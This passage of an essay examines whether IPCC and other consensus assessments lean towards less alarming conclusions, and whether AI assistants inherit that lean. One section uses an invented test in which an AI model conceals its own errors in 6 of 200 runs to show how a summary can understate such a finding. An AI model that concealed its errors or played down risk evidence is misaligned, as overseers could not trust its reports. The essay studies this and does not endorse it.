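# Consensus conservatism in expert assessments, and whether AI assistants inherit it

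## How consensus assessments are written and what it means to understate a risk

A consensus assessment is a report in which a panel of experts jointly states what the published evidence on a question shows. Governments ask for such reports when the literature has grown too large for any official to read and misreading it would have serious consequences. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC in 1988, and it has 195 member states.

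Some historians and scientists hold that expert panels tend to choose the less alarming conclusions that the evidence allows, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". Others answer that the assessments have been accurate, or that the public summaries lean toward alarm. The dispute now matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, because people ask them what the evidence on some danger shows, including evidence about AI systems. The assistants also learned to write partly from the careful prose of experts. Whether a panel or an assistant understates a risk depends on which meaning of "understate" we use. The way a panel arrives at a sentence shows how these meanings differ.

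### From papers to a summary that governments approve

The IPCC's authors are volunteers who read and weigh published research; the IPCC does none of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and the Bureau, the panel's elected leadership, selects them. For the Seventh Assessment Report, now in preparation, the IPCC appointed 664 experts from 111 countries out of 3,771 nominees. Under the current rules of procedure (IPCC, 2013), Lead Authors write the sections of a chapter and Coordinating Lead Authors are responsible for the whole chapter. Contributing Authors supply text, graphs or data. Each chapter also has two to four Review Editors, who check that the authors deal properly with criticism but do no drafting themselves.

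Suppose several dozen papers estimate how far the sea will rise along one stretch of coast by 2100. In this invented example, they together support a middle value of 0.6 metres and a two-in-three chance that the rise falls between 0.4 and 0.9 metres. They also support a one-in-twenty chance that it exceeds 1.5 metres, because an ice sheet might collapse.

The Lead Authors turn these papers into a first draft of the chapter. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use government and industry reports if they check the quality. Outside experts then comment on the draft. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, reviewers volunteer and the panel admits them based on relevant expertise. The IPCC (2026) scheduled this first review of the Seventh Assessment's physical-science volume for 10 August to 2 October 2026. The authors then write a second draft and a first version of the Summary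 for Policymakers, a short text for ministers and their staff. Experts and governments review both at the same time. After another revision, governments send final written comments on the Summary.

The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on all the volumes of the Sixth Assessment, completed in 2023. The physical-science volume alone received 78,007, of which 51,387 were on the second draft. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the panel publishes the comments and the answers. The panel also sets a cut-off for new literature. In the Sixth Assessment, a journal had to have accepted a paper roughly one to three months before the authors finished the final draft. Even a striking result that missed the cut-off had to wait for another report, and full assessments appear only every five to seven years.

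By now the sea-level finding exists at up to three lengths. The chapter has room for the full range of estimates and the differences between ice-sheet models. The optional Technical Summary condenses the chapters for readers with some training. The Summary for Policymakers may have only one sentence on the subject, so somebody has to decide which numbers to include.

At the final stage, governments "accept" the chapters and the Technical Summary as a comprehensive and balanced account without going through the text, and the cover of the volume must carry the notice that it is "not approved in detail". They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, which means that delegates discuss it line by line until they agree. The scientists who drafted it are in the room, and the IPCC (2024) explains that their presence keeps any change consistent with the underlying report. Afterwards, the authors may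 change the chapters only to fix grammar, make minor edits or bring them into line with the Summary.

De Pryck, who observed the panel's plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes approval as partly a disagreement about how to interpret the science and partly multilateral diplomacy, especially when a sentence touches on relations between states or the UN climate negotiations. People who have studied the sessions disagree about whether the delegates' changes make the text milder or sharper.

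Governments also decide whether a report gets written, what its outline is and when it appears. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes a session in Addis Ababa in October 2026 that ended without a timetable for the Seventh Assessment, the sixth such failure in a row. The IPCC was also due to review its rules of procedure, but it postponed the review at its March session in Bangkok.

Those rules allow the authors to present more than one view. Lead Authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, and Review Editors must ensure that significant remaining differences appear in an annex. A panel that smooths over a disagreement does so out of habit or under pressure, contrary to the written procedure.

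### The words for uncertainty

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales to keep "likely" from meaning something different in every chapter. The likelihood scale ties words to probabilities: "virtually certain" (99 to 100%), "very likely" (90 to 100%), "likely" (66 to 100%), "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%), "unlikely" (0 to 33%), "very unlikely" (0 to 10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%). The confidence scale has five steps, from "very low" to "very high", and expresses how good the evidence is and how far the sources agree, without assigning a probability. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three later IPCC special reports, notes that the scheme had not changed since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales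 remained unclear.

The categories are so wide that "likely" covers probabilities of both 67% and 97%. An author who uses it for a 97% probability follows the rules but leaves out information. Mastrandrea and colleagues recognized this problem and preferred that authors give a probability range or the full distribution when they know enough to do so. They added that when the evidence is overwhelming, it may be appropriate to state a finding as fact, without a qualifier.

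### Three ways to understate the same sea-level rise

In the earlier example of the invented coast, the middle value is 0.6 metres, the two-in-three range is 0.4 to 0.9 metres, and the chance of more than 1.5 metres is one in twenty.

A panel can understate a risk by setting its central estimate, the most likely or middle value of a projection, too low. For example, it might report a middle value of 0.4 metres for sea-level rise when the papers it reviewed support a higher one. This is the easiest kind of understatement to catch, since anyone can compare the figure with the papers and, decades later, with tide gauge readings.

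Or the panel could write that the sea will "likely rise by 0.4 to 0.9 metres". The figures are right, but the sentence leaves out the tail, the unlikely and extreme part of the range. "Likely" allows up to a third of the probability to lie outside the stated range. If a third does, and it splits evenly, the chance of a rise above 0.9 metres is about one in six, and the reader learns nothing about how far above. That can be the number that matters most to somebody designing a flood barrier. Suppose a rise of more than 1.5 metres did forty times the damage of a smaller one. The one-in-twenty tail would then contribute 0.05 × 40 = 2 units of expected damage, about two-thirds of the total, while everything else would contribute 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Mastrandrea and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that risk depends on both probability and consequence, and encourage authors to report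 the tails.

A panel can leave out unlikely, extreme outcomes without anyone meaning to hide them. The guidance note warns that groups converge on a view and grow overconfident in it, and that they stay anchored to the values in earlier reports. Both habits can make a range too narrow. The note recommends that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts.

The remaining possibility is that the wording is weaker than the evidence, as in "some studies suggest that sea level may rise by about 0.6 metres, and larger rises cannot be excluded". This sentence gives the correct middle value and mentions the tail. But "some studies" refers to several dozen that agree on the direction, and "may" is used even though hardly any of them cast doubt on a rise. "Cannot be excluded" could describe a chance of one in twenty or one in a million. Words and phrases that weaken a claim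 in this way are called hedges. A hedge is accurate when the evidence is weak, and understates the risk only when the evidence is stronger than the hedge implies.

The three faults are independent. A panel might put the middle value slightly too high and still leave out the tail, overstating and understating the risk in one sentence. The two sides of the argument about climate assessments often bring evidence about different faults. A good match between past projections and later temperatures is evidence about the central estimates, but it shows very little about whether the authors neglected unlikely disasters or wrote "may" where "will" was warranted.

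It can also be ambiguous whether a statement is too low compared with the evidence available at the time or with what eventually happened. If the sea at the invented coast did rise by 1.6 metres, that alone would not show that a panel was mistaken to report a one-in-twenty chance of passing 1.5, since events given that probability should happen about one time in twenty. The IPCC makes this distinction in its protocol for correcting errors, which covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had when they wrote.

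### False alarms and missed dangers

Anyone who reports on risk can raise a false alarm by reporting a danger that does not exist (a Type I error, or false positive) or miss a danger that does (a Type II error, or false negative). Given the same evidence, a panel that demands more proof before it warns will raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangers, and only better evidence can reduce both errors. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors that they can frame a finding to minimise either kind of error, and that the choice affects which information gets emphasised.

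How much proof to demand depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed danger. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because the warning is wasted if there is no danger. Silence has an expected cost of *pM*. Warning is therefore cheaper whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally harmful, a warning is justified once the danger is at least 50% likely. If a missed danger is nine times as harmful, that threshold falls to 10%, and someone who warns exactly at the threshold will be wrong nine times out of ten even though each warning is justified. A string of false alarms therefore does not by itself prove exaggeration. Someone who has never raised a false alarm may still have poor judgement, because they may have left many dangers unreported.

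An assessment can avoid part of this choice by printing *p* and letting readers weigh the consequences themselves. But it must still decide which findings to leave out, because a summary has limited room.

### How an AI assistant is made

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Developers make one in roughly three stages.

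In the first, they train the model on a very large collection of web pages, books, scientific papers, and computer code. The program predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual word, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the actual word more probable. After enough repetitions, it can continue almost any kind of text in a suitable style and reproduce much of the factual content of its training text. It does not yet reliably answer questions, and may follow a question with more questions.

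Next, the developers train the model to respond like an assistant, using example requests and good replies written by people or by other models under people's supervision. The method is still next-word prediction, but on a much smaller and more selective set of texts.

The last stage is preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that human or AI raters score higher. In a common version, the model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer, then adjust the assistant to produce answers with higher predicted scores. Other versions skip the second model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, or use an AI system to rate answers against a written list of principles.

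Preference training rewards answers that raters prefer, but a rater may be unable to tell whether a summary of forty papers is fair. In mathematics and programming, developers can supplement the ratings with automatic checks of whether a proof is valid or code runs. No comparable check exists for whether a summary has given a worrying result its proper weight. If assistants systematically overstate or understate dangers, preference training could introduce that bias or leave it uncorrected, as could the choice of texts and examples in earlier training stages.

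### Six runs out of two hundred

In an invented example, a developer runs a test on an AI model 200 times. In every run the model makes an error during a task and then has to report on its work. It reports the error in 194 runs and conceals it in the other 6. Human readers have checked all 200 transcripts, so the count is not in doubt. A result like this is an alarming alignment finding, meaning evidence that an AI system deceives, sabotages, exceeds its authority or otherwise acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

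The observed rate is 6/200, or 3%. Another 200 runs might have produced 4 cases or 9, so the true rate could be somewhat lower or higher. The Wilson interval is a standard way of saying by how much. For an observed proportion *p̂* in *n* runs its limits are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p̂* = 0.03 and *n* = 200 it runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. It reaches further up than down because a rate cannot fall below zero. If the model went on to make 100,000 errors in ordinary use, and behaved there as it did in the test, one would expect some 3,000 concealed errors, with anything from 1,400 to 6,400 compatible with the result.

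Now consider three one-line summaries that an assistant might write.

A reader who relies on the sentence "There is no strong evidence of concealment" will miss a danger. Six checked cases are conclusive evidence that the model sometimes conceals its errors. Six is a small number and 3% is a low rate, so the test doesn't show that the model does this often. But the sentence has all three faults from the sea-level example. It gives no rate, omits the upper end of the interval, and uses words that would also fit a test that found no concealment.

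The sentence "The model conceals its errors" is correct in the sense that "ticks carry Lyme disease" is correct, although many ticks don't carry it. But most readers will take it to describe a habit, and the model disclosed its errors 97% of the time. Someone who withdraws the model from all use because of this sentence may be responding to a much larger danger than the test found.

"The model concealed its own error in 6 of 200 test runs (3%, 95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%)." This wording is slightly longer, but it gives both the central estimate and the upper end. It leaves open whether 3% is tolerable, which depends on what the model is for. A rate that hardly matters in a recipe planner could be disqualifying in software that handles hospital prescriptions. The framing can still easily mislead, since "disclosed its error in 97% of runs" describes the same 200 transcripts but sounds like praise.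 Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people take a 10% chance of dying more seriously than a 90% chance of surviving, and recommend reporting both.

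## The case that assessments lean towards less alarming conclusions

The best-known complaint that scientists understate danger came from James Hansen, a climate modeller then at NASA. Car manufacturers had sued California's air regulator, and their lawyer asked Hansen to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed with him that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. He could not name anyone on the spot. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, writes that this dismayed him, because the relevant scientists he talked and wrote to seemed deeply worried about the ice sheets. He attributes their public silence to "scientific reticence", a reluctance to state alarming conclusions before the evidence is complete.

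Hansen's examples come from his own career. In 1978 John Mercer warned that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist came across as more authoritative, and he believed that scientists who preached caution found research money more easily. After Hansen's 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of the paper. In 1989 a reporter for *Science* covered a meeting where Hansen seemed to stand alone in claiming that greenhouse warming had arrived. Participants told the reporter that most of them would probably agree with him in a secret ballot, but they were bothered that a colleague was telling Congress things they were "reluctant to say" themselves.

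The 1989 remarks are the strongest evidence because they come from the reticent scientists themselves. In the funding story, the department could just as well have thought the paper was weak. Hansen conceded that he saw no way to prove scientists were reticent about ice sheets.

Hansen's own forecast makes it even harder to prove that scientists were being reticent. He assumed, for illustration, that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that this amount would double every decade. Over nine decades that adds up to 511 cm, which is where he got his figure of about five metres this century. He admitted that he could not prove the doubling time. A glaciologist might have kept quiet because five metres seemed far too high, and outsiders cannot tell that kind of disagreement from reticence. BioEd Online reported at the time that Hansen's impatience with scientific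 caution made other scientists uncomfortable.

Hansen thought the IPCC's reticence was probably unavoidable because most of the world's governments must agree on its reports. Rather than ask it to change, he wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to study the ice sheets separately and report in plain language. In *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015) objected that he had treated reticence as a matter of style, of whether scientists speak up, when it also affects what they conclude. For example, if the evidence supports an estimate of 60 cm of sea-level rise, a panel that publishes 45 cm makes the published estimate wrong, whereas a scientist who only declines interviews does not.

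Two years earlier, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues had made the charge about substance most fully in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They argue that scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". They begin with earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations, which they read as showing that the projections were mostly accurate or underestimates. They found an exception on hurricanes, where the IPCC's claims were somewhat more forceful than those of ten experts who later reviewed the question. Most of their argument rests on two episodes that they reconstruct in detail.

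### Antarctic ice in the 2007 report

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated rapidly, the sea could rise by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. The IPCC had traditionally used models of whole ice sheets to project how much they would add to sea level. In the decade before its Fourth Assessment Report (2007), observers saw parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than those models simulated. Some experts thought this was a passing fluctuation, but many specialists revised their views of the ice sheet's future. The IPCC now had to project sea level with models that could not reliably simulate how fast ice would flow into the ocean.

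According to Brysse and colleagues, the scientists who projected sea-level rise for the IPCC's 2007 report had at least four options. They could have used the existing ice-sheet models and explained their faults. They could have made rough estimates by several simpler methods and published them all, but they decided against this, partly because the work was too new to have been peer reviewed. They also considered adding up the better-understood contributions and calling the total a probable lower bound. They chose instead to add up what they could calculate reasonably well: the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers and melting at the surface of the ice sheets. They included a small amount for ice flow, assuming it would continue much as before, and published a projected rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century.

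The IPCC's summary, in a passage that appears on RealClimate (2007), discloses that its sea-level models lacked the full effects of changes in ice flow because the published literature gave no basis for including them. The passage also explains why the new ranges were narrower than those in the 2001 report. The midpoints were within 10% of the 2001 averages, and the 2001 ranges would have been similar if both reports had treated the uncertainties in the same way. Many readers missed these explanations. Hansen complained of numerous media reports that the IPCC had "reduced" its forecast, and of commentators who then dismissed anyone who spoke of a rise of metres.

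Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, said that many people had urged the authors to extrapolate but "we dug our heels in", because they didn't know enough to give an answer. He and two others involved, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon, later told interviewers that the decision was the best possible with the information they had. New findings soon gave them some support, including evidence that a Greenland glacier had sped up and then slowed again. Hansen replied that one slowing glacier no more disproves the loss of an ice sheet than a cold snap disproves global warming.

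A shortage of evidence explains why the authors rejected the models and the rough estimates, but it explains less well why they did not call their total a probable lower bound. That label required only the judgement that ice flow was more likely to speed up than to slow down, which the previous decade's observations supported. The printed range was defensible for the processes it covered, and any fault lay in how they treated the possibility of a higher total. Soon afterwards, several individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. In 2013 Brysse and colleagues still wrote that only time would tell whether the 2007 range was too low.

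### The Arctic ozone hole that did not form

In January 1992 a NASA research campaign found much more chlorine monoxide than normal in the Arctic stratosphere, a sign that severe ozone loss could follow when sunlight returned in spring. On 3 February the agency announced that a major ozone hole, like the one over Antarctica, could develop within months. Some of the key reactions need the surfaces of cloud particles that form only in extreme cold. The late winter turned out warmer than expected, so the particles didn't form and no hole developed.

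By early May, a *Washington Times* editorial had accused people at NASA of creating a panic out of "ideological environmentalism", and a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had called the episode another blow to the agency's credibility. A scientist at NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, implied that NASA's work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman promised that the agency would not issue another press release until it had a complete story. Nineteen years later, after an unusually long cold spell, Arctic ozone fell to its lowest recorded level, leaving a hole comparable to those over Antarctica in some years.

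NASA's warning said "could" and had the chemistry right, so it may have been justified even though no hole appeared. But the episode is only indirect evidence for the least-drama thesis, since the scientists in it predicted too much. It shows that they were attacked for doing so, and that one agency responded by raising its standard of proof. Brysse and colleagues add that they know of no comparable case in which environmentalists or the political left attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Several scientists, including Oppenheimer, did criticise the 2007 sea-level range in print as too cautious, but that was much milder treatment than NASA got.

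### What the interviews add

Did scientists who remembered such attacks then write milder assessments? Between 2008 and 2011, Brysse held open-ended interviews with ozone scientists and assessment authors, and O'Reilly did the same with scientists who studied or assessed the West Antarctic ice sheet.

Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, told Brysse that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle", by which people who cry wolf too often are not believed when the danger comes. He also suggested that for many of the IPCC's recent scenarios, scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to the IPCC's second and third assessments, said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He said that industry had "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, lead author of the 1995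 chapter that first definitively attributed warming to human activity, and that later authors became more careful.

Shanklin's remark is the most direct evidence in the paper, because it describes a difference between what scientists believed and what they published. But it is one man's account, years later, of what other people thought, and nobody had recorded their private guesses. Harris gives his own view of the reports and a plausible reason for it, which another contributor might dispute. The interviews with Alley, Gregory and Solomon point the other way. Together, these accounts establish that some insiders believed in the bias and could describe how it worked, but not how large it was or that it altered a particular number. If panels kept and published the private estimates that the IPCC's guidance recommends, readers could compare them with those in the reports.

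### Why a panel might lean towards the milder conclusion

Brysse and her colleagues attribute this tendency mainly to the ordinary scientific values of dispassion, moderation and self-control. A dramatic result provokes emotion, which feels out of place in science, so scientists hold it to a higher standard. To separate this effect from politics, the paper uses the dispute of the 1980s and 1990s over whether a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. No industry lobbied for a gradual extinction, yet many geologists resisted the impact theory. The palaeontologist Dale Russell observed that a colleague faced with a catastrophic explanation would look for an alternative that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

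The example is good evidence that distaste for drama can influence scientists without outside pressure. It may be weaker evidence about climate scientists, because geologists had their own reason to distrust catastrophes, which they had associated with miracles and the clergy since the nineteenth century. Scientists also put the burden of proof on any new claim, which would hold back a surprisingly reassuring result too.

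The need for agreement can also make an assessment less alarming, even if no one on the panel dislikes drama. *Discerning Experts* (2019), by Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, examines assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet, and calls the felt need to speak with one voice "univocality". Panel members fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing, so they look for conclusions everyone can accept. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a Scientific American article by the same group, gives an example in which most experts think an answer lies between 1 and 10, but some believe it could be as high as 100. The panel reports 1 to 10 because everyone accepts that range, and leaves out the possibility of 100.

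This procedure biases a report towards milder conclusions only if the disagreement is about the high end. If the minority had thought the answer might be as low as 0.1, the same procedure would have removed the low values and made the report more alarming. The argument is therefore strongest for quantities such as ice loss, where the known uncertainties are mostly about how bad things could get.

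The authors apply the idea to the 2007 report. Nearly all the experts agreed that West Antarctica could disintegrate, they write, but some expected this only in the far future, some thought it might happen sooner, and some considered the data too poor for any short-term estimate. Everyone could accept a long-term risk, so the panel reported a risk that was not imminent. By 2019 the authors were calling the 2007 estimates "almost certainly too low". They also say that they found no reason to doubt assessments overall, and that nobody can tell whether univocality affected a given assessment without examining it closely. Their account of the 2007 report is hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper, which says the IPCC's authors wrote that there was "no consensus" on the long-term future of the Antarctic ice. In either version, the panel gave no number for the short-term danger.

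Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, argue that outside attacks push assessments towards less alarming conclusions. They draw on the historian Paul Hirt's study of official estimates of how much timber loggers could sustainably cut on US public land. Industry hired skilled experts to attack research that favoured less logging, while optimistic research met no comparable challenge. The accepted estimates ended up more than twice as high as later work could support, although the scientists may have believed they were giving their best judgement. Freudenburg and Muselli expect the same in climate science, where critics scrutinise alarming findings but let reassuring ones pass, and scientists who try to be fair to both sides then give too much credit to the less closely examined claims.

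Brysse and colleagues accept that this happens but doubt it is enough to explain the pattern they describe. The fiercest attacks took place in the United States, whereas the IPCC draws its authors from all over the world, and the pattern is older than several of the best-known attacks. They think outside pressure matters mainly because it pushes scientists in the direction they already lean.

Assessments also favor processes that models can quantify. The IPCC's 2007 report left out changes in ice flow because they couldn't be calculated, and none of the IPCC's projections up to that time included carbon released by thawing permafrost. Frozen soils hold an estimated 1,672 gigatonnes of carbon, more than twice the amount in the atmosphere, and thawing could release part of it and cause further warming. Leaving out a process amounts to assuming that it has no effect or, as with ice flow, that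 it won't change. Both of these omissions make the future look milder, although leaving out a cooling effect would make a projection too warm.

### Why fear of error is not enough

Hansen suggested that scientists prefer to stay in a comfort zone where they need not worry about being slightly wrong. Brysse and colleagues object that someone who fears all errors equally has no reason to prefer a low estimate to a high one. Staying close to what colleagues have already said doesn't explain a lean towards low estimates either, because it should leave some estimates too high and others too low. If the errors mostly fall on one side, scientists must fear over-prediction more than under-prediction.

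Assessments may lean towards less alarming conclusions because scientists expect more harm from overestimating a threat than from underestimating it. A *Scientific American* article on *Discerning Experts* reports that many expect to lose credibility for an overestimate and to suffer little or nothing for an underestimate. They call a low estimate "conservative", although it can leave people with too little time to prepare. Hansen had also noted that the danger of raising a false alarm feels more immediate than the danger of failing to act on a real threat. Critics attacked NASA within three months, whereas an author who underestimates the sea level of 2100 will probably never hear about the error.

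None of these authors puts the point in numbers, but a standard result from decision theory does. Suppose an author is uncertain about a quantity *X*, such as the rise of the sea in centimetres, and must report a single figure *r*. Every centimetre of over-prediction costs the author *a*, and every centimetre of under-prediction costs *b*. Now let the author consider adding one more centimetre to the report. If the true value is at or below *r*, the addition costs *a*. If it is higher, the addition saves *b*. Adding the centimetre is worthwhile as long as

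*b* · P(*X* > *r*) > *a* · P(*X* ≤ *r*).

The author stops where the two sides are equal, which happens when

P(*X* ≤ *r*) = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The best report is therefore the *b*/(*a* + *b*) quantile of the author's own belief. With equal penalties, this is the median, however heavy the penalties are. This puts the objection of Brysse and colleagues in mathematical form, since fear of error shifts the report away from the median only if one error is penalised more than the other. The rule is also the warning threshold from the discussion of false alarms, applied one centimetre at a time. The author adds each further centimetre only if the chance that the sea will rise that far exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*).

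If an author is penalised three times as heavily for over-predicting sea level rise as for under-predicting it, then *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, and the author reports the 25% quantile. If the author's belief follows a normal distribution centred on 60 cm with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the report is 60 − 0.674 × 20, or about 46.5 cm. The author thinks it 75% likely that the sea will rise further than this.

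The gap grows with the author's uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 5 cm the author would report 56.6 cm, and with 40 cm, 33 cm. Unequal penalties should therefore do the most harm where knowledge is poorest, as with ice sheets, and much less for well-studied quantities. The public may also face the opposite imbalance, losing more from an underestimate than from an overestimate. If a sea wall that is too low costs three times as much per centimetre as one that is too high, planners need the 75% quantile, about 73.5 cm, which is 27 cm more than the author reported.

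This shows how honest people could produce a one-way error, but not that they did, because nobody has measured the penalties *a* and *b* for people who write assessments, and one can reproduce almost any shortfall after the fact by choosing a suitable ratio of *a* to *b*. A panel can also avoid the problem by publishing its whole distribution, although the same penalties might then tempt it to trim the upper end.

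### Counting the IPCC's hedges

If scientists dislike dramatic statements, their wording should show it. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted 3,191 official uncertainty terms in the physical-science volume of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, of which 1,979 expressed confidence and 1,212 likelihood. They ranked the terms by strength, giving "very likely" and "very unlikely" the same rank because both express the same degree of certainty.

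Most of the terms came from the middle of the scale. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the 136 confidence terms were "medium" or lower, and 58% of the 120 likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The average rank was 3.3 out of 5 for confidence terms and 3.5 out of 6 for likelihood terms. The most certain likelihood terms, such as "virtually certain", never made up more than 8% of the terms in any part of the report's main text. The researchers call this tone "remarkably conservative" and contrast it with the overwhelming agreement among scientists that humans are changing the climate.

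They suggest three causes: the IPCC's own guidelines, the complexity of the subject, and "seepage", in which political attacks make scientists more cautious. Only the last is a bias, and complexity alone could produce many of the middling terms. For example, the report states as fact that the total human and natural effect on the Earth's energy balance is positive, then rates the contributors separately. Four of these, including carbon dioxide, get high or very high confidence, and six get low or medium. Counting the terms therefore makes the passage look mostly doubtful, even though its main conclusion is certain.

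The count leaves out the main conclusion because that conclusion carries no uncertainty term. It also leaves out some of the boldest sentences in the report, such as the one that calls the warming of the climate system "unequivocal". Herrando-Pérez and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the IPCC's system and want a separate top category for facts. These omissions also make the count a flawed measure of tone.

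The paper that counted these hedges attributes them partly to the advice to report the tails, meaning unlikely but extreme outcomes. Critics who say that assessments err on the side of least drama want more of this reporting. But a panel that discusses unlikely disasters will use more expressions of low confidence, so its report will look more timid by this measure. Showing that the hedges understate the risks would require comparing the wording of individual findings with the studies behind them, which the paper did not attempt. Its count does show that a minister who reads the summary will rarely see the strongest terms on the scale.

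### New findings in four newspapers

Freudenburg and Muselli look for the bias by comparing later findings with what a panel concluded. If the panel read the evidence fairly, nobody should be able to predict whether the next finding will be worse or better than the panel said. If new findings keep coming out worse, the panel probably understated the problem.

Freudenburg and Muselli needed a sample of new findings that nobody could accuse the IPCC of selecting, so they took it from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Earlier research had found that these papers exaggerated scientific dispute about warming, so they expected the papers, if anything, to favour findings that made the problem look smaller. For 1998 to 2002 and for 2008, they searched the issues of January, February, July and August, when editors would be most interested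 in the weather. After discarding editorials, letters and stories about policy, they had 137 articles on new scientific results. They classified each article by whether its news was worse than the scientific consensus of the time, about as expected, or better.

| Period | Worse than expected | As expected | Better than expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 89 | 13 | 4 | 106 |
| 2008 | 28 | 2 | 1 | 31 |
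| Both | 117 (85.4%) | 15 (10.9%) | 5 (3.6%) | 137 |

Bad surprises outnumbered good ones by 23 to 1, a ratio that chance cannot produce but selection might. Freudenburg and Muselli point out that journals and reporters prefer a surprise to a confirmation, which would explain why so few articles reported confirmations. That preference wouldn't explain why the surprises were mostly bad, unless editors also prefer bad news to good, which the study doesn't check.

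The study's safeguard is also weaker than it looks. The newspapers' known slant came from stories that gave equal space to both sides of a political argument. Freudenburg and Muselli explain that they trusted science stories as a sample because these usually come from different reporters, who quote other scientists and no lobbyists. For the same reason, the slant may never have affected those stories. The classification is another weakness. The senior researcher spot-checked the first coder's decisions and found no disagreements, but having two people classify every article independently would have been a stricter test.

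The pair urged caution about the result and called for tests by other methods. Still, even considerable selective reporting would leave a large imbalance. If newspapers were three times as likely to print a bad surprise as a good one, the findings available to them would still have been worse than expected about eight times as often as better than expected. Selection could explain the whole result only if the newspapers, and the journals that supplied them, favoured bad surprises by 23 to 1.

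## The case that assessments are sound or lean the other way

Gavin Schmidt, who directs the NASA institute that Hansen once led, reviewed the cases Hansen and Brysse had used in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019) and found them "weak tea" as evidence that scientists avoid drama. He thinks the ice-sheet and ozone episodes show that scientists trust what they can calculate more than what they can only describe, and that they should state more clearly when a prediction depends on conditions, as the 1992 ozone warning depended on a cold spring.

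If scientists dislike drama, they should resist a frightening result even when it comes from a model. A preference for numbers should instead lead them to accept that result but leave out worries that haven't been quantified. Schmidt's best example is the claim that ice shelves could break up and cause rapid ice loss. The claim was dramatic, but scientists took it seriously, and it rested on quantitative modelling. He writes that they later toned it down because of a better statistical analysis.

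He also points to scientists who made dramatic predictions and got them wrong. In the 2010s Wadhams and Maslowski predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve exponentially. Schmidt was one of their critics and said the prediction had no physical basis. In 2008 Keenlyside and colleagues predicted imminent global cooling, which Schmidt also thought was poorly founded. The cooling case is useful because a scientist who only wanted to avoid alarming people about warming would have had no reason to object to that prediction.

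But a few outspoken individuals tell us little about how a panel behaves. A commenter signing as "stefan" and writing as a climate scientist replied under the post that such people are exceptions. Another commenter, Urs Neu, described another danger that models cannot yet capture. Arctic warming might weaken the large waves in the high-altitude winds that steer weather enough to make California's dryness almost permanent. Neu called this speculation and said that scientists hardly discuss it because the models simulate those winds badly.

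Schmidt's explanation therefore involves a different motive, but assessments may still understate the risk, at least where the missing processes mostly make things worse. The motive still matters for the remedy, because better ice-sheet models would correct understatement caused by a preference for numbers but not by a distaste for drama.

Schmidt's other complaint is that the reticence thesis is hard to disprove. Anyone who likes a doomsday theory can dismiss the experts who reject it as too timid to speak, and timid experts will not admit that they are timid. That is a fair warning about how people use the thesis, although some of the insiders Brysse interviewed came close to admitting that they were. Schmidt also considered whether scientists deliberately play down the worst cases to keep the public hopeful enough to act. They would have to believe that the truth demotivates people and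 that the deception was worth the risk to their credibility. He found little evidence for any of this.

### When a high bar is correct

Scientists are right to resist some alarming claims. Schmidt's example is a sudden release of Arctic methane large enough to change the global climate. He writes that there isn't enough methane there, and that no such release happened when the Arctic was warmer than today, both in the early Holocene, roughly 10,000 years ago, and in the warm period before the last ice age. A scientist who reads a new paper predicting such a release should start out doubtful. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how much the paper should change their mind.

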